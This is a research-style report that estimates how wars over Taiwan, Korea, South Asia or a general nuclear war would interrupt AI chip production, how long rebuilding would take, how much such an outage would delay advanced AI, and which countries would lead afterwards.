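**Site and power.** Eleven months passed between the announcement and the start of construction. Patel and colleagues found that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones. A fab also needs a lot of water and as much electricity as a small city. According to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023), TSMC expected a Phoenix fab making 20,000 wafers a month to use 4.75 million gallons of fresh water a day, even after recycling. In an emergency, a government could waive most permits and build on land that already has power and water, such as TSMC's site of more than 1,100 acres. That could cut this step to a month or two, but if the grid were damaged, this step could become the slowest.

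Money helps most with constructing the building, because a builder can hire more crews and work around the clock. More than 10,000 construction workers had helped build the Phoenix site by the end of 2022, according to TSMC (2022). TSMC still brought over building firms from Taiwan that it had worked with for years, and three of the five companies involved were Taiwanese. Exyte, which builds fabs, has estimated that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, which suggests how much time experienced builders and quick permits can save.

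**The clean room.** Workers next install the clean room and the pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. TSMC lacked people for this work in Phoenix and turned to Taiwan for them. Emergency spending can't train such people in a few weeks, but it could finish buildings that are already under way. The second Phoenix fab was due to receive its machines from the fourth quarter of 2026 and the third from September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Some of the construction would therefore already be done if a war happened in the next few years.

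A fab can replace a few lost machines quickly if their makers are unharmed. A fire at Renesas's Naka plant in March 2021 destroyed 23 machines, and the company had restored 88% of the lost capacity a little over two months later, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council. Replacing Taiwan's machines would take years. ASML has recently delivered around 50 EUV machines a year. If a war destroyed 150 in Taiwan, a plausible number, ASML would need about three years to replace them, even if it sold none to anyone else. More money would raise that rate only slowly, because ASML depends on Zeiss for mirrors that very few people know how to make.

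**Transferring the process.** The fab's engineers then have to learn a recipe of many hundreds of steps and reproduce it on their own machines. Even with a mature process and Taiwanese help, TSMC's first Phoenix fab took about two years to go from the first machines to volume production. TSMC plans to do this in about a year at the second fab. Success would be good evidence that an experienced local team saves time, although the second fab's 3 nm process also comes from Taiwan.

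**Yield.** A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so engineers often wait months to learn whether a change has worked. They can test parts of the process separately but can't run many complete trials in a year. Samsung has struggled with yields for years, despite having plenty of money and the same EUV machines as TSMC. TSMC also had trouble with WaferTech, an American fab it decided to build in 1996. Patel and colleagues report that operations there took four years to stabilize and that profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan.

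### How much the engineers matter

Tacit knowledge affects nearly all of these steps, and it is the part of the industry that money can't replace. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that a small group of key employees may hold much of the important knowledge at TSMC. If so, a rescue operation wouldn't have to move the company's tens of thousands of workers, but someone would have to identify the right people during a war. Yadav and Reason also doubt that all the engineers who left would return afterwards, since they might have good jobs abroad by then.

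Their reluctance to return would make it harder to rebuild in Taiwan but easier to rebuild elsewhere. A few hundred experienced people who reached Phoenix could probably save its fabs years of trial and error. If nearly all of them died, Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade would seem about right for matching TSMC's pre-war yields on its newest processes. Making useful AI chips would take less time, because the Phoenix fab already makes them on an older process.

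### How far money and AI could speed things up

The AI boom shows how slowly chip supply grows even when customers will pay very high prices. The boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. James reported in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) that TSMC planned to spend up to $64 billion in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast that TSMC would still be unable to meet demand fully for at least two more years because it has to build and equip clean rooms first, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

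Some of that delay was the chipmakers' choice. They are reluctant to expand aggressively, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A fab that stands idle after a boom loses its owner a lot of money. If governments guaranteed to buy the output after a war, that reluctance would mostly disappear. But the car industry's chip shortage, which began in 2020, lasted for years, although cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips and mostly older kinds. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites the shortage as evidence that adding capacity takes years even when the task is fairly easy.

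American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War is a more encouraging precedent. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government paid for a synthetic rubber industry, and output rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But companies already knew the chemistry, and rubber factories don't need anything like EUV machines. The precedent therefore supports optimism about buildings, packaging plants and older fabs more than about the newest fabs.

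AI tools would probably help most with redesigning chips. Moving a design from TSMC's process to Intel's or Samsung's takes a lot of engineering, mostly done on computers, and AI could shorten that work by many months. AI could also search a fab's records for the cause of a fault and help train new technicians. AI can't make concrete set sooner or move wafers through the fab much faster. There are no good public measurements of the total time saved. A guess of 10 to 30% off the time from groundbreaking to volume production seems reasonable for the next few years, mostly from faster process transfer and yield improvement.

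Governments could gain more time by deciding which chips to make first. Taiwan's capacity below 20 nm equals about 35 fabs that each process 20,000 wafers a month, the size TSMC first announced for Phoenix, and nobody could build that many in a few years. AI processors need far fewer fabs. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of 800 square millimetres. If two thirds of them work, one wafer supplies 20 accelerators with two dies each, and one fab of that size could supply nearly five million accelerators a year. The United States could therefore restore much of the supply of AI processors long before the supply of chips for phones and cars recovered.

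Packaging and memory would then limit how fast chip production recovered. Packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs because they don't need EUV machines and can tolerate more dust. In August 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan to convert into a packaging plant, and was installing machines there the following year. Without Taiwan's staff and suppliers, a similar conversion in Arizona might take two years.

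### Recovery after a general nuclear war

None of this applies to the worst versions of case D, in which survivors would have to rebuild all of industry. Several researchers think the survivors would eventually manage it. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery above 95% even if 99.9% of people died, which would leave about eight million. Luisa Rodriguez concluded in 2020 that a collapse of civilisation would be unlikely to lead to extinction, even if most people died. Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, has also argued that industry would probably return.

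They argue first that survivors would still have libraries and skilled people on every continent, so nobody would have to rediscover that electricity or vaccines are possible. Farmers would have crops that took thousands of years to breed, and ruined cities would hold huge amounts of refined metal. There would probably also be many more survivors than in MacAskill's example. Robock and Xia estimate more than six billion deaths, which would leave around two billion people, about as many as were alive in the 1920s.

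These estimates are informed guesses, because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed and recovered. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, which regained its population in little more than a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan. Survivors would also find less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrial countries did, and they might fight over what remained. The biggest limitation for forecasting chip production is that MacAskill's estimate sets no time limit on recovery, so one that took 300 years would count as a success.

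Leading-edge chips would be among the last products to return, because only a very large market can pay for them. The $64 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 is about a quarter of what New Zealand's economy produces in a year. TSMC also relies on thousands of suppliers, many of which sell one specialised product to the entire world. A country of a few million people couldn't support such firms, and neither could a region whose trade had collapsed. Survivors could also salvage working chips from old phones, cars and data centres for years, so they would have less reason to build a new fab.

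It took about 60 years to get from the first integrated circuit to EUV production. People with textbooks and old machines to study could go faster, but each generation of chipmaking tools relied on the factories of the one before. Even a general war with little cooling could set the industry back a long way if it destroyed ASML and Zeiss. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use the technology in volume until about 2019. If Japan and Taiwan were spared, they might make weaker AI chips with older lithography much sooner.

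### Likely lengths of the outage

The ranges below are judgements of how long rebuilding would take after the fighting ends. Published estimates are available for comparison only for case A. "Volume" means the number of AI chips made per year before the war, not the output of the whole chip industry.

| | Few or no new AI chips | Return to pre-war volume |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Taiwan** | 1–3 years | 3–8 years |
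| **B: Korea** | 0–2 years | 2–5 years |
| **C: India and Pakistan, trade continues** | No outage | 1–2 years |
| **C: India and Pakistan, trade collapses** | 2–6 years | 4–12 years |
| **D: little cooling, most of East Asia spared** | 5–15 years | 15–40 years |
| **D: severe famine or East Asia destroyed** | Several decades to more than a century | Longer, possibly never |

In case B, production might never stop completely, because Micron could keep supplying some memory and other memory makers could convert ordinary lines. The range for case C is long because harvests damaged by the changed climate could disrupt trade for five years or more, and idle fabs would lose staff in the meantime.

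The figures for case A depend on the date of the war. In early 2027, Arizona would have one working fab and no plant for TSMC's advanced packaging. By 2030, if TSMC and Amkor keep to their schedules, it should have two or three fabs and an advanced packaging plant. After a war then, the period with almost no new AI chips could shrink to less than a year.

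## How much a chip outage would delay advanced AI

A chip outage is a period in which factories make few or no new AI chips. An outage of three years could delay advanced AI by more or less than three years. Data centres outside the war zone would keep running, and researchers could find ways to get more out of the chips they had, so AI would keep improving, but more slowly. The delay could be longer if the war destroyed data centres, killed researchers or left nobody able to pay them.

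### What a lost year of chips costs

Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of AI computing power eventually grows at the same rate. At 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 100 units today was 40 units a year ago, so 60% of it is less than a year old. In another year it would reach 250 units. Losing that year's chip output would therefore mean 150 fewer units, or 1.5 times today's entire stock. Losing two years' output would mean 525 fewer units.

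Actual growth has been less steady. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the stock's growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts it at 2.6-fold for the most recent year, which is close to the steady case.

### A simple model of the delay

AI improves because developers use more compute and find better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A). If C triples and A doubles, effective compute grows sixfold.

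Natural logarithms simplify the calculation because they turn multiplication into addition. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.92 log units a year, which is c in the model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their growth rate, a, is 1.10 log units. Effective compute then grows by 2.02 log units a year, or about 7.5-fold.

Now suppose that a war stops the supply of new chips for T years. Some chips fail, so the stock shrinks at a rate d. Algorithms keep improving, but only at a fraction f of their old rate. By the end of the outage effective compute has grown by T × (fa − d) log units, when it would otherwise have grown by T × (c + a). The shortfall is the difference, T × (c + d + (1 − f)a). If growth then returns to its old rate, AI stays behind by the time it takes to grow that much:

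Delay = T × (c + d + (1 − f)a) / (c + a)

For a three-year outage, with d at 0.1 and f at 0.7, the shortfall is 3 × (0.92 + 0.10 + 0.33), or about 4.05 log units. Dividing by 2.02 gives a delay of two years.

The formula assumes that chip supply recovers fully as soon as the outage ends, but a return to pre-war volume would probably take several more years. Unless output then grew faster than before the war, the world's compute would stay behind its pre-war trend by the whole recovery time, and new chips would soon far outnumber surviving ones. For capabilities that were still far off when the war began, the formula therefore works better if T is the time until output returns to pre-war volume and d is dropped.

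### When advanced AI is already close

Suppose instead that developers need only 2.7 times as much effective compute as they have now, or one more log unit, to build some very capable system. Without a war, they would build it in half a year. During the outage, effective compute would still grow by 0.67 log units a year, so they would build it in a year and a half. The delay would be one year, even if the outage never ended.

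With these numbers, developers could still reach any capability during a three-year outage if it had been less than about a year away at the pre-war pace. The full length of the outage would affect the timing only of capabilities further off than that.

Estimating how long a chip outage would delay advanced AI requires a view on how near advanced AI is. Some well-informed people think it is close. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of recent progress implies superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly everything, within a year. If that extrapolation is right, a war over Taiwan in 2027 might delay superintelligence by only a few months or a year. If it is wrong and superintelligence is ten years away, the same war could delay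 it by several years.

### Current figures for the model

The threefold figure for algorithms is an older estimate, and it covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all the stages together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives about sixfold, but its different methods produce results ranging from no progress to 50-fold a year. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually treat it as the part of AI's improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Errors in the compute data therefore cause errors in the estimate.

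The table gives the delay from a three-year outage for different values of f and a, with c and d as before.

| Algorithms' pace during the outage | 3-fold a year before the war | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the old rate | 2.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 70% | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |

The large disagreement about a changes the delay by a few months. Uncertainty about f changes it by more than a year.

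A single company can have a higher c than the world, because it can take a growing share of the world's chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If a company's compute quadruples each year, the model's delay rises from 2.0 to 2.2 years. Such a company could also keep adding compute for a while during an outage by buying or renting other firms' chips.

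**Chip lifetimes.** There is no good public data on how long AI chips last, so d is an assumption. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in processors and their memory had interrupted a training run on about 16,000 Nvidia chips roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9% of those chips a year, but technicians can get many faulty chips working again. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company still had seven- and eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Owners usually replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and during an outage they would have no newer ones to buy.

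But an outage might also cut off replacement memory, power supplies and network parts. Owners could take parts from some servers to repair others, though this would use up the stock faster over time. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the delay from a three-year outage from 1.9 years to 2.3 years, so failing chips add much less to the delay than lost chip production does.

If a war destroyed data centres holding half of the world's AI chips at the start, the formula would add only about four months to the delay, because effective compute normally doubles in roughly that time. This assumes that the industry can grow as quickly from a smaller base. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most of the stock would therefore survive a war confined to Taiwan or Korea, but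 a general nuclear war would put most of it at risk.

### Whether algorithms can improve without new chips

Researchers test a new algorithm by training models with it, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released. Those experiments could continue during an outage. But all the algorithmic progress measured so far happened while the supply of compute was growing quickly, and it may have depended on that growth.

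In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as total research effort, including staff and compute. One simple reading is that a constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year. On that reading, a rough calculation shows that if effort stopped growing when the war began, algorithms that would have become 27 times as efficient in three years would become only 4.3 times as efficient. In log terms this is 44% of the old pace, so f is 0.44. The same calculation gives an f of about 0.7 over the first year and 0.2 over ten years, so a value estimated from a short outage would be too optimistic for a long one.

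The closest published model to this one is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone, so extra researchers, human or AI, couldn't make up for missing chips. They chose this assumption partly to keep the model simple, and they say the model holds only as long as compute is the bottleneck.

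*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some direct evidence that compute matters this much. Gundlach and colleagues broke down past progress into individual innovations and tested many of them at different scales. They estimate that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so some of what looks like steady invention may result from growing compute. They estimate progress of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If only the small-scale part continued during an outage, f would again be about 0.44.

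In the most extreme version of this view, progress would eventually stop until chips returned, because any new algorithms researchers found would work well only on larger computers than anyone had. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because runs kept getting larger. If researchers knew that no more chips were coming, they would have good reason to seek other improvements. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, trained a competitive model in 2024 with unusually little compute, although it could also learn from the published work of better-supplied companies.

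Economists treat this as a question of substitution, meaning how well more research labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The baseline version suggests that labour can replace compute quite well. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and in it a lack of compute can hold progress back however much labour there is. Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the whole debate relies on unreliable data and that AI companies should run experiments to settle it.

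For an outage of a few years, an f between 0.3 and 0.8 seems reasonable if human researchers do most of the work. It could be higher if AI systems do the research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted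 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

In the model, c + a doubles from 2.02 to about 4.04 log units a year. If c stays the same, algorithms must improve about 2.8 times as fast to make up the difference. Cotra makes a similar calculation and gets 2.5 to 3 times. She adds that researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter just as much, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to produce that speed-up, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

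If this faster pace had become normal before the war, a three-year outage with f at 0.7 would delay advanced AI by about a year and a half instead of two years. A system one log unit away would arrive in six months instead of three.

But f might well be lower in such a world. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so during an outage their number could grow only through better software. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing power, but Epoch AI attributes that largely to newer chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence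 that AI can speed up research when compute is growing, but it doesn't show how much of the speed-up would last if that growth stopped.

Tests of AI working alone have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems. Such test questions also differ from the problems that come up when training a real language model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did well on the engineering but not on the research itself. These results fit with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas themselves and leave the coding and testing to AI, and they could keep doing so after a war if they and their data centres survived.

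AI might eventually improve itself fast enough to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared in early 2025, based on a reported fourfold gain in engineers' productivity over 16 points. They think the reported gain is probably too high, but also that the return per point is rising. If the return passed 15% before a war, f could exceed 1 and keep growing, and a chip outage might then cause hardly any delay.

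### Moving chips from users to research

AI companies use many of their chips to answer users' questions. In an outage, they could make a one-time shift of some of those chips to research. If a company used half its chips for users and moved half of those to research, its research compute would grow by 50%, equal to about five months of normal growth in its chip stock. Moving all of them would double research compute, equal to about nine months of normal growth.

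Moving chips from paying customers to research would also be expensive. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An outage would raise prices further, so a company that made this move would give up its most profitable business when investors were least willing to lend. Companies might well move research chips to paying customers instead. A government that wanted faster progress could order or pay them to favour research.

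It could also give one developer its rivals' chips. An amateur simulation of an invasion of Taiwan, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that this would multiply the leading American company's compute by 2.5. That would offset one year of that company's lost growth but would not change the world's total compute.

Developers could also get more from their existing chips by letting a training run last nine months instead of three, or by using some of their experimental compute for a final run. This might produce one much more capable model during the outage, but it would leave less compute for finding the next improvement.

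### What the model leaves out

The model measures AI progress with one number, effective compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects that also uses effective compute, lists some weaknesses of this measure. Better algorithms may do more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new ones. Some calculations also have to happen one after another, so more chips can't speed them up. The first weakness matters more after a war, because most progress might then come from running existing AI with less compute, and the most advanced systems might arrive later than the model predicts.

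The formula also assumes that the surviving chips have power, staff and funding. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a city, and a government with a damaged grid might not supply it. Researchers could leave for military work or go home to their families. A financial crash might hurt AI companies more than the loss of chips would, because investors are paying for growth that would no longer be possible. If a war stopped all AI research for a year and nothing else changed afterwards, the delay would be almost a year longer.

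A government that saw AI as decisive for the war could pay for chips, power and researchers that private investors would no longer fund. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders might start secret state projects if they recognised AI's importance during the fighting, but that the two sides might also attack each other's fabs and data centres. Money alone can't end an outage quickly, so state spending would mostly offset the loss of private funding and increase f.

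The next table applies the formula to the estimates of how long chip output would take to return to pre-war volume. It covers capabilities that were still far off when the war began. The calculations use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms before the war, and results are rounded to the nearest half year.

| War | Return to pre-war volume | AI delay if f is 0.7 | AI delay if f is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
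| **A: Taiwan** | 3–8 years | 2–5 years | 2.5–6.5 years |
| **B: Korea** | 2–5 years | 1–3 years | 1.5–4 years |
| **C: India and Pakistan, trade continues** | 1–2 years | 0.5–1 year | 1–1.5 years |
| **C: India and Pakistan, trade collapses** | 4–12 years | 2.5–7.5 years | 3.5–10 years |

The column for 0.3 is more realistic for the longer recoveries, since algorithmic progress would probably slow over time. Case D is missing because the formula doesn't suit a general nuclear war. Most AI researchers and data centres are in countries that would be under attack, so algorithms might stop improving and survivors might lose some existing knowledge. The delay would then be about as long as the industrial recovery or longer: decades in the milder versions and possibly more than a century in the worst.

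### How forecasters treat war

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper by the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is one of the few forecasts that includes war. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions that they thought transformative AI required. They gave a 70% probability to the condition that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would derail progress. Their overall estimate was 0.4%, mostly because of the other nine conditions. Without the war condition, it would have been about 0.6%.

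Critics objected that the forecast relied too much on TSMC, since Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its graphics chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that AI could succeed without TSMC, but that losing the company would probably delay it by a handful of years. Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung from other customers, redesign its chips for another process and solve the early production problems, and then somebody would have to build new fabs.

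The objection is stronger today because Samsung and Intel both sell 2 nm chips, and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for their capacity. But it leaves out packaging, which would limit output even if the two companies could make all the processors. The "handful of years" also fits the two to five years in the table. The 30% chance of derailment now seems less plausible. A delay of a few years can push advanced AI past 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived shortly before then, and after the progress of 2025 and 2026 a much earlier arrival looks likely.

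Most other forecasters leave war out. The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasts usually assume any conflict over Taiwan would be about AI, although China could invade for unrelated reasons. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't mention a possible conflict in its overall forecasts. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post calls the first figure a little high. The chance of a nuclear war is much lower, but a conventional invasion could also stop Taiwan's fabs.

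Forecasters can reasonably leave war out if they state that they are assuming nothing interrupts AI development. Leaving it out matters more in a forecast of what will actually happen. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a Taiwan war before advanced AI arrives, and expects such a war to delay its arrival by three years, should add about seven months to the average arrival date.

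## Who would build advanced AI after the war

A nuclear war could change which country leads in AI, whether companies or governments run its development, and how many serious competitors remain. Any of these could change without the others. After a war over Taiwan, for instance, the United States might still have the most computing power but hand control of it to the military.

### The United States and China after a war over Taiwan

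*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States and China would both lose Taiwanese chips, so the chips they already owned would matter more, and the United States owns far more of them. The United States would also stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. After that, the balance would depend on whose factories grew faster. The United States would have TSMC's fab in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China's fabs would be hard to stop without bombing them, but their chips are weaker. If the two countries disabled each other's fabs, the United States might have the advantage because of its larger stock. The author is unsure who would come out ahead and would like someone to model it carefully.

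Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million units at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or a little more than a million units, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips provided about 660,000 more units through 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing power.

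If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold again in 2026, it would reach about 52 million units by the end of the year. At shares of 72% and 10%, the United States would have about 37 million and China about 5 million.

Chinese companies also rent processors in other countries. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that the American stock of computing power will be six or seven times all the computing power Chinese companies can use in 2027. It would be 12 times as large if the United States strictly blocked renting and smuggling and withdrew its licences for advanced chip sales. A war would very likely bring all of these measures at once. China could therefore lose about half of its usable computing power even if none of its data centres were hit.

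Production is harder to forecast. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 units of computing power in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei has also relied on imports, including the TSMC dies and South Korean memory found in a teardown of its leading 2025 processor. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million units a year by 2028. In an optimistic case where Chinese HBM capacity grows 18-fold in four years, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

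Suppose the war came at the start of 2027 and the United States then received no new AI chips for years. If China added a million units a year, it would have 9 million by the end of 2030, far below the American 37 million. If its output instead rose to 5 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, it would have about 27 million by the end of 2030 and would overtake the United States during 2031.

American production would probably restart before that. Nvidia's 2026 processors average about four units each. One fab of the size first planned for Phoenix could supply nearly five million of them a year, or almost 20 million units, once it had packaging and memory. At a quarter of that rate, it would still make about five times as much as Huawei in 2028. China could overtake the United States only if packaging in Arizona were years late and Chinese memory makers also roughly matched the most optimistic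 forecasts.

Rapid growth in China is especially doubtful during a war. Chinese fabs use foreign lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced ones until after 2030. The United States and its allies would stop selling China new machines and servicing the ones it already has.

The United States has weak points too. China makes about half of the world's circuit boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*). Boards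 and servers are much easier to make than processors, so these shortages would probably set the United States back a year or two rather than a decade.

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China stopped relying on Taiwan for chips much sooner than the United States did, a disruption in Taiwan would hurt the United States more. China seems to be preparing to do without Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign foundries for advanced chips. But the benefit to China is limited by what its own fabs can produce, and for now they make very few advanced chips.

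A lead in computing power doesn't guarantee a lead in AI. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models with a fraction of the chips, and their practice at saving compute would be especially valuable in an outage. However, American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If the accusations are true, a war that cut off access to American models would also slow Chinese developers.

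### Captured plants and a negotiated peace

TSMC's newest logic lines would be of little use to China without EUV servicing and Japanese resists. Some memory and packaging plants might be more useful. China's worst shortage is of HBM, which Micron makes in Taiwan. At least one recent generation of Micron's HBM can be made without EUV, and TSMC's packaging plants don't need EUV either. China would still have to take the plants undamaged, keep their staff and do without American parts, so a large gain is unlikely. But the value of capturing Taiwan would depend on these plants as well as on its most advanced fabs.

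A peace settlement could help China more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might agree to loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. China might get these concessions without a full-scale war, by blockading Taiwan or seizing some outlying islands. An American government that didn't expect very powerful AI soon might not mind making them, and might see China as a new market for American companies.

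The United States has already traded chip access for other things in peacetime. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the country had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get rare-earth shipments moving again. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for China. A president trying to end a nuclear war would have a much stronger reason to make such concessions.

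During an outage there would be few new chips to offer, so China would probably ask for machines, parts and servicing, which would be worth more than chips in the long run. In Rhodium Group's peacetime forecast, the ratio under strict controls in 2030 is 17 to one if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly and five to one if it expands quickly. A settlement that gave Chinese fabs better machines could bring the ratio much closer to five to one.

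### Wars in Korea and South Asia

Losing South Korean HBM in a Korean war could reduce Nvidia's output to a fifth of its 2026 level, about 4.6 million units, which is still five times Huawei's output. Huawei's output would also fall, because about a third of its 2026 processors use foreign memory.

China would still gain some bargaining power. With South Korea's plants gone, it would have the largest memory industry left, and American server makers would badly need ordinary memory. If China had stayed out of the fighting, it could offer that memory in exchange for processors or chipmaking tools. If American and Chinese forces had fought each other, such trade would be unlikely for years.

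A war between India and Pakistan would change very little among the leading AI developers as long as trade continued. American companies would lose more chip designers than Chinese companies would, because Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all have large design centres in India, but the American companies would keep their processors and most of their staff.

If trade collapsed, Taiwan and South Korea would exchange their remaining chips for food and fuel. The United States normally exports both, while China imports most of its oil and a lot of food. The American lead would therefore probably grow, unless smoke damaged American harvests so badly that the country had no food left to export.

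### After a general nuclear war

A general war could remove the United States, today's leader in AI. If the United States and Russia destroyed each other's cities and China stayed out, China would probably have the largest working stock of AI chips. It would also have many engineers and its own coal. It would lose access to foreign chipmaking machines and servicing, and famine could still stop its fabs for years. But it could rebuild an industry for 7 nm chips with much less outside help than any other country.

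Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, if spared, would have better fabs. Japan also has many of the materials, and its toolmakers include Tokyo Electron, one of the world's largest, and Nikon and Canon, which make older kinds of lithography machines. Together, the three countries could probably build AI processors again, though not the newest kinds once their EUV machines wore out. But they would have lost American military protection, so China might be able to make Taiwan work for it without a fight.

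If East Asia were destroyed as well, the surviving states would be very different from today's AI powers. In a 2022 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that Australia and New Zealand were among the places most likely to feed themselves after a nuclear war. Australia has universities, energy and minerals, but no company there makes advanced chips. Malaysia has many chip packaging plants. Singapore has fabs for older chips and memory but imports nearly all of its food. Brazil and Argentina have farmland and hydroelectric power but hardly any chipmaking.

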